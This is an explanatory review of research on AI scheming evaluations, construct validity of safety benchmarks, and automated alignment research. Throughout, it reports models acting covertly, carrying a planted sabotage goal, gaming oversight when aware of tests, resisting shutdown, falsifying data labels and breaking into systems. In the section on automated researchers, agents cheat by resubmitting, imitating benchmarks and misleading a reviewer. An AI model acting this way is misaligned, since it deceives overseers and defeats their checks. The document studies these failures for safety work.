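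Later assessments make different claims. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises its contributions to system cards, developers' reports on how they tested a new model. In December 2024 Apollo found that OpenAI's o1 was capable of basic "in-context scheming", in which a model learns its goal, and that it is misaligned, from the material it is given. By November 2025 Apollo was judging whether a model could cause catastrophic harm by scheming. In July 2026 it reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Such a comparison is easier to support than an absolute claim, but each model in a series could pass while the risk slowly rose.

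OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures a different behaviour, *verbalized metagaming*, which is reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. *Oversight gaming* is the special case in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to emphasise that this section measures only what the model writes. Metagaming is fairly easy to check for in a transcript, but to identify oversight gaming, a reader must also decide what the result was supposed to mean and whether the reasoning led to the action. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so a clean transcript from Astra is weaker evidence than one from Sol.

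### How awareness of testing clouds the results

In the 2025 study, the researchers put models in situations where acting covertly would help achieve a goal, but never told them to act covertly. The model might have received the goal from the researchers, inferred it from the context or acquired it in training. Models from several companies acted covertly, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

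They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, to read and reason about a set of written rules against covert action before acting. The training used a narrow set of situations. They tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total, which other researchers had built independently to be unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

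The effect was much smaller on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where the training reduced deception from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because the tests use different methods, and says it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller.

Both organisations point out that training against scheming could either remove it or teach a model to hide it better, and the scores would look the same. This is a concern partly because models sometimes recognise a test. o3's reasoning referred to being tested in 2.3 percent of runs before the training and 4.5 percent afterwards. For o4-mini, the figure rose from 0.9 to 5.5 percent. When the researchers edited o3's reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed thoughts about being tested and less common if they added them.

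Explicit mentions of a test are too rare to explain the whole improvement. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in all of the 4.5 percent of runs in which it mentioned a test, its rate of covert action would have been at most 4.9 percent, still far below the original 13 percent. But a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and nobody can count those cases by reading its reasoning.

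Apollo also tried the anti-scheming training on a model with a known hidden goal. The researchers first trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor, then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, though further probing found cases where the model acted on it. The experiment is valuable because the researchers knew what to look for. However, they didn't make the model resist the training, and a system that worked to protect its goal might be harder to change.

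The problem of models' awareness of being tested has grown since. During a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve a model's abilities, the model went from mentioning being tested in 2 percent of runs to 20.6 percent. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Apollo found such awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's runs at high reasoning effort. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend precisely.

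A low score for bad behaviour can therefore be hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught and reported it, and so would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

### Lessons from the study of apes

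The sharpest criticism of this research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. It compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers recorded such successes without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to talk with his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every session and analysed the videos. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences", 16 signs long, was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

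Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. Most retellings leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Summerfield and colleagues' second complaint is about missing controls. In one study of sandbagging, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after it was instructed to. A model that follows instructions would do the same, so the result doesn't show a tendency to deceive. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 percent of games, which they accept as good evidence. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just be poor play.

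They also argue that the studies rarely specify what would count as scheming or what simpler hypothesis they are testing it against. Nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered after receiving conflicting advice about which of two desserts to recommend. If the conflict is instead between finishing some maths problems and shutting down, the same wavering can look like resistance to shutdown. Clearer instructions greatly reduce such resistance, which fits the explanation that it comes from the conflict.

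Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to the loose use of mental terms. One study concluded that models "often know" when someone is evaluating them, because the models could sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. They compare this to concluding that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones. The experiment that edited o3's reasoning is better evidence, because it connects the model's reasoning about testing to its behavior.

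Some researchers whose work was criticised have accepted that any study of how often models misbehave needs controls. They still defend using anecdotes to test absolute claims. If a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, a single violation refutes the claim, even without a control group. This is a good defence as long as nobody treats the violation as evidence of how common such behaviour is.

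Defenders of scheming research are less willing to give up mental language. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so any study of deception has to attribute something like beliefs to the model. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose role as a villain reveals nothing about his own character. Defenders reply that users deal with the character the model is playing, so its apparent beliefs and aims are what matter. This reply is strongest for agents with access to real systems, because their actions have real effects whatever role they are playing. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

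Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they concede that their comparison with apes fails in one respect. Apes' abilities stayed the same while researchers argued, but AI systems improve every few months, so waiting for a perfect study has a downside.

### Whether later studies meet the standard

The OpenAI and Apollo study appeared two months after the critique and addresses much of it. The study defines its proxy, reports rates over many situations, compares models before and after training, and tests whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. But the researchers designed the situations to make covert action useful, and Apollo calls them non-typical. The rates therefore can't show how often models act covertly in ordinary use.

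In September 2026, Ruan, Nair and colleagues published a larger study, *SchemeArena*, with 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task that it is supposed to be able to complete honestly. They separately varied whether the agent also has a long-term goal, how much pressure it is under, how detailed a hint it gets about pursuing the goal, and what part of its work someone monitors. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this kind of control. Across five agents, an explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most.

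That finding leaves their main question partly open. If an agent schemes mostly after someone gives it a goal, it may only be following instructions. But Ruan and colleagues also observed some scheming with all the factors switched off, which this explanation doesn't cover.

The way they chose the scenarios also limits what the rates mean. They kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it during a trial run. Suppose one scenario in ten passed this filter and models schemed in 30 percent of runs on those. The rate over all the original scenarios could be as low as 3 percent. Comparisons between conditions are less affected, since each condition uses the same scenarios. Human raters also gave a sample of the scenarios only 2.7 out of 4 for solvability, and an agent that misreports its work on an impossible task may be covering up a failure rather than serving a hidden goal.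 Two studies are too few to judge a whole field, but they show that researchers can run controlled experiments on scheming.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two of the standard checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and a test should distinguish that ability from others (*discriminant validity*).

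The simplest model of this assumes that system i's score on test j is

x_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij,

where θ_i is the system's underlying ability, λ_j is how strongly the test reflects it, and ε_ij is everything else. If the scores and abilities are standardised and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Tests with λs of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. That is reassuring if both tests claim to measure θ, but worrying if one of them claims to measure something different.

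In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to safety benchmarks. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on safety tests. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, also have a correlation of about 0.82.

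Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call *safetywashing*. On some other tests, more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation was −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back a user's preferred answer. For three tests of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, the correlations were between −0.28 and −0.43.

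Even two measures of the same property can differ in this way. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared error in the model's stated confidence to a second term, a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives 95 percent confidence and is right 99 percent of the time scores 0.0016 + 0.0099, or about 0.012. A model that always gives 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0 + 0.24, which is far worse even though it is perfectly calibrated. Across the models that Ren and colleagues studied, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

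The models are now old, and the correlations may have changed. A test can also be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, had a correlation of 0.89 with capability, but researchers use it to study how much a method of oversight helps a judge, not to compare models' raw scores. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. Their result is a strong reason to report the correlation with capability before claiming progress on safety.

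*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a broader review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, found that such checks are often missing. About 78 percent of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often had contested definitions. Only 53 percent of all the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

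These percentages are approximate because reviewers who checked the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the tests that companies run before releasing a model.

Those tests need the same checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The forum post *OpenAI’s Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites less favourable results from outside testers. UK AISI found that Astra took malicious actions in up to 12 percent of simulated runs where it was unclear whether the rules allowed internet access. Apollo caught it falsifying data labels in 0.17 percent of runs of a research task. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because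 the situations differ, but they show that a model that never fails one test of "staying in scope" can still fail others. OpenAI's system card also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Tests and theorems

Researchers can test the actual system, including everything a mathematical model of it would leave out. By asking a language model trained to write insecure code unrelated questions, researchers found that it gave malicious answers, which no theorem about idealised agents had predicted. Tests also let people compare systems that nobody understands well enough to prove anything about.

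But a test can miss behaviour that is too rare to appear in the runs. Its result also applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there, which is doubtful if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

A theorem can cover cases that nobody tried. The proof about the collision-avoidance networks holds for every position and speed in its range, and the theorems about debate cover a dishonest system that knows a judge is watching. But a theorem applies to a real system only if the system meets its premises, and often only an experiment can show whether it does. For debate, the experiment would have to show whether training has reached the equilibrium that the theorems require. Neither a theorem nor an experiment can make up for a poor definition. Even a proof that a model never takes covert actions, as the 2025 study defined them, would not establish that it has no hidden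 goal.

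## Automated research: what AI systems do with problems that have a score

Good definitions have become more valuable because AI systems can now do much of the work that follows. In 2026 these systems made fast progress on problems whose solutions people or computers can check, most clearly in pure mathematics.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For a single number, f(x) = 2x + 1 is such a map. Its slope is 2 everywhere, and another polynomial, (y − 1)/2, undoes it. For several numbers, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope and measures roughly how much the map stretches a small region around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map then undoes the original everywhere.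 *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes the question as open since 1939.

On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample. He had found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, as *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) recounts. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out in three lines:

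f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, since an inverse would have to send that one point back to three.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the three points on paper in a few minutes, and a computer algebra program can confirm the determinant almost at once. The check doesn't require trusting Alpöge or Claude, or knowing how they found the formula. Understanding the formula took longer, and Gao credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation four days after the announcement. The conjecture is now known to be false for three or more variables and is still open for two.

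Most mathematical results are much harder to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with a version for Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

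Even after Lean accepts a proof, experts have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem, and that the result is new. In August OpenAI had announced ten other mathematical results, and Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting used existing ideas without proper credit. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), one mathematician wrote that a senior colleague had found one of the October papers unintelligible, although it was about one of his favourite problems.

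Some safety problems are already in a form that suits these systems. An internal OpenAI model refuted a version of ARC's conjecture about estimators, and ARC's estimation contest has a score that both people and AI systems can try to improve. Many alignment problems have benchmarks, though few are mathematical statements.

### Turning ten failures into scores

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten common failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. The researchers first narrowed each failure to one behaviour. For example, they defined deception as a model under pressure stating something it knows to be false. They treated lying on instruction as a separate problem because a method that reduces one might not reduce the other.

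For each failure they chose a small open model with room to improve and three to five sets of test questions. If a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap that a method closes on one test is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which is zero if any share is zero, so they had to improve the score on every test. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

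Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, write a short paper describing a method before seeing any results, train the small model for about half an hour, and post the score where the others could see it. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

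The agents had no access to the test questions and no information about a further benchmark for each failure. This hidden benchmark tested the same behaviour in a new setting. For example, one failure was obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material a model is processing. Unlike the other tests, its hidden benchmark used an agent with access to tools. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

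Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tried it on models up to 4.7 times larger, where it still helped. They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI system invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure, whether the conversations lasted one, three or five turns.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. It also says they did so without degrading the models' capabilities, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The models' instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because, with 200 prompts, it could detect only a fall of more than roughly 11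 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The 65 percent result is impressive for a training set of about 2,400 examples, but it covers only the ten failures the researchers measured.

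### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the 30 ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to find a method that beat it.

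Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea without seeing a score they could use to improve it, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts at each failure. The best score from so many attempts is also partly luck. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50 and the measurements varied with a standard deviation of 5, the highest measured score would be about 63.

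Anthropic's most striking figures also need careful reading. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85 percent of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six human researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 percent. Compared with the best human proposal rather than the average, the agents' best method performed 20 percent better.

Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the methods the agents find. They also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

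### How the agents cheated

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none produced a method that the researchers reported.

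These numbers are reassuring only if the monitor caught most of the cheating. Anthropic thinks it did, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It warns that future models may not reveal them. The monitor was also the same model as the agents, so it may have overlooked the same things they did.

Two similar experiments came earlier in the year. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) described agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This task stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can score it by measuring how well the strong model performs. The paper reports that the agents outperformed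 human researchers. Anthropic has since said that Claude can cheat in this kind of research by extracting test answers from a remote server and by reporting only its best results.

### Whether stating problems is now the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues write that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", who have more promising directions than time to pursue them. Some people infer that if agents can now make progress on any problem with a score, the bottleneck becomes stating the problems and building the tests. This seems right for problems that already have a good test. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their human researchers $150.

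But a score that is good enough for people may not be good enough for agents that try hundreds of methods, because a wider search is more likely to find methods that raise the score without solving the problem. This can happen without any agent breaking a rule. Chen and colleagues found that when agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. Using several benchmarks helped, but they could all share a flaw. The doubts about what safety benchmarks measure become more serious as agents optimise for them.

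A commenter on the 2026 paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. The engineers had been asking whether the automation met its specification, and outside researchers had to point out that pilots could be mistaken about what the autopilot was doing.

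Agents also have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. For example, nobody had a benchmark for emergent misalignment before researchers came across it. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict new failures, but those predictions would be hard to score until the failures appeared.

Much alignment research has no score. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), separates work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from what he calls conceptual research. An experiment can test whether a monitor catches deliberate sabotage, and a proof can establish whether a debate protocol has a certain property. Conceptual research addresses questions that neither can settle, such as what should count as manipulation or whether a safety argument has overlooked something important.

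Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable work first and using it to improve the methods people need for judging the rest, including conceptual research. Examples are scalable oversight and ways to see inside a model or detect scheming. He thinks the plan has a real chance of working. One commenter on the essay doubted that alignment research done this way would keep pace with work on capabilities, because developers can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. Chen and colleagues also worry about pace, because the failures that matter most may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow.

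An AI system could propose the missing definitions too, but someone would have to judge them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this is where automation is most likely to go wrong, even if no system is scheming. They call such work "fuzzy" and hard to supervise, and fear that unnoticed errors in it will leave people wrongly confident that a system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper lists several reasons to expect more of these errors from AI systems than from people. Training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, the remaining mistakes may not resemble human ones, and people may be unable to evaluate some of the systems' arguments.

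Using many AI reviewers may not help much, because systems that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten reviewers each have a one in ten chance of missing an error. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it one time in ten billion. If they are copies of one model that always miss the same errors, all ten will miss it one time in ten.

ARC's researchers made this kind of judgement when they saw that some estimators had the formal property they had specified but weren't mechanistic. An agent told to find estimators with that property would have counted these as successes. AI systems could help by searching for such counterexamples, which might quickly rule out a bad definition. But if they found none, someone would still have to decide whether the definition captured the intended idea.

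### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents clear research questions with no automatic test of the answers. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper, which involved researchers at UK AISI, was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tables is given data that differ from what it was built to handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and money for computing. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

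They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon, and settled for less interesting claims. The agent working on tables dropped six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no method of the kind it had sought would work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

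People had already stated both questions clearly, but this was not enough, because the agents lacked a reliable way to tell whether they were getting closer to an answer. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

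Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress, because developers could train agents to satisfy it. Their experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good. Training against a reviewer would also turn its verdict into a score that agents might learn to exploit, though Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in this experiment, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

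Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had their own views on how to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. They repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw most of the same failures, although this agent spent all its credit in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.
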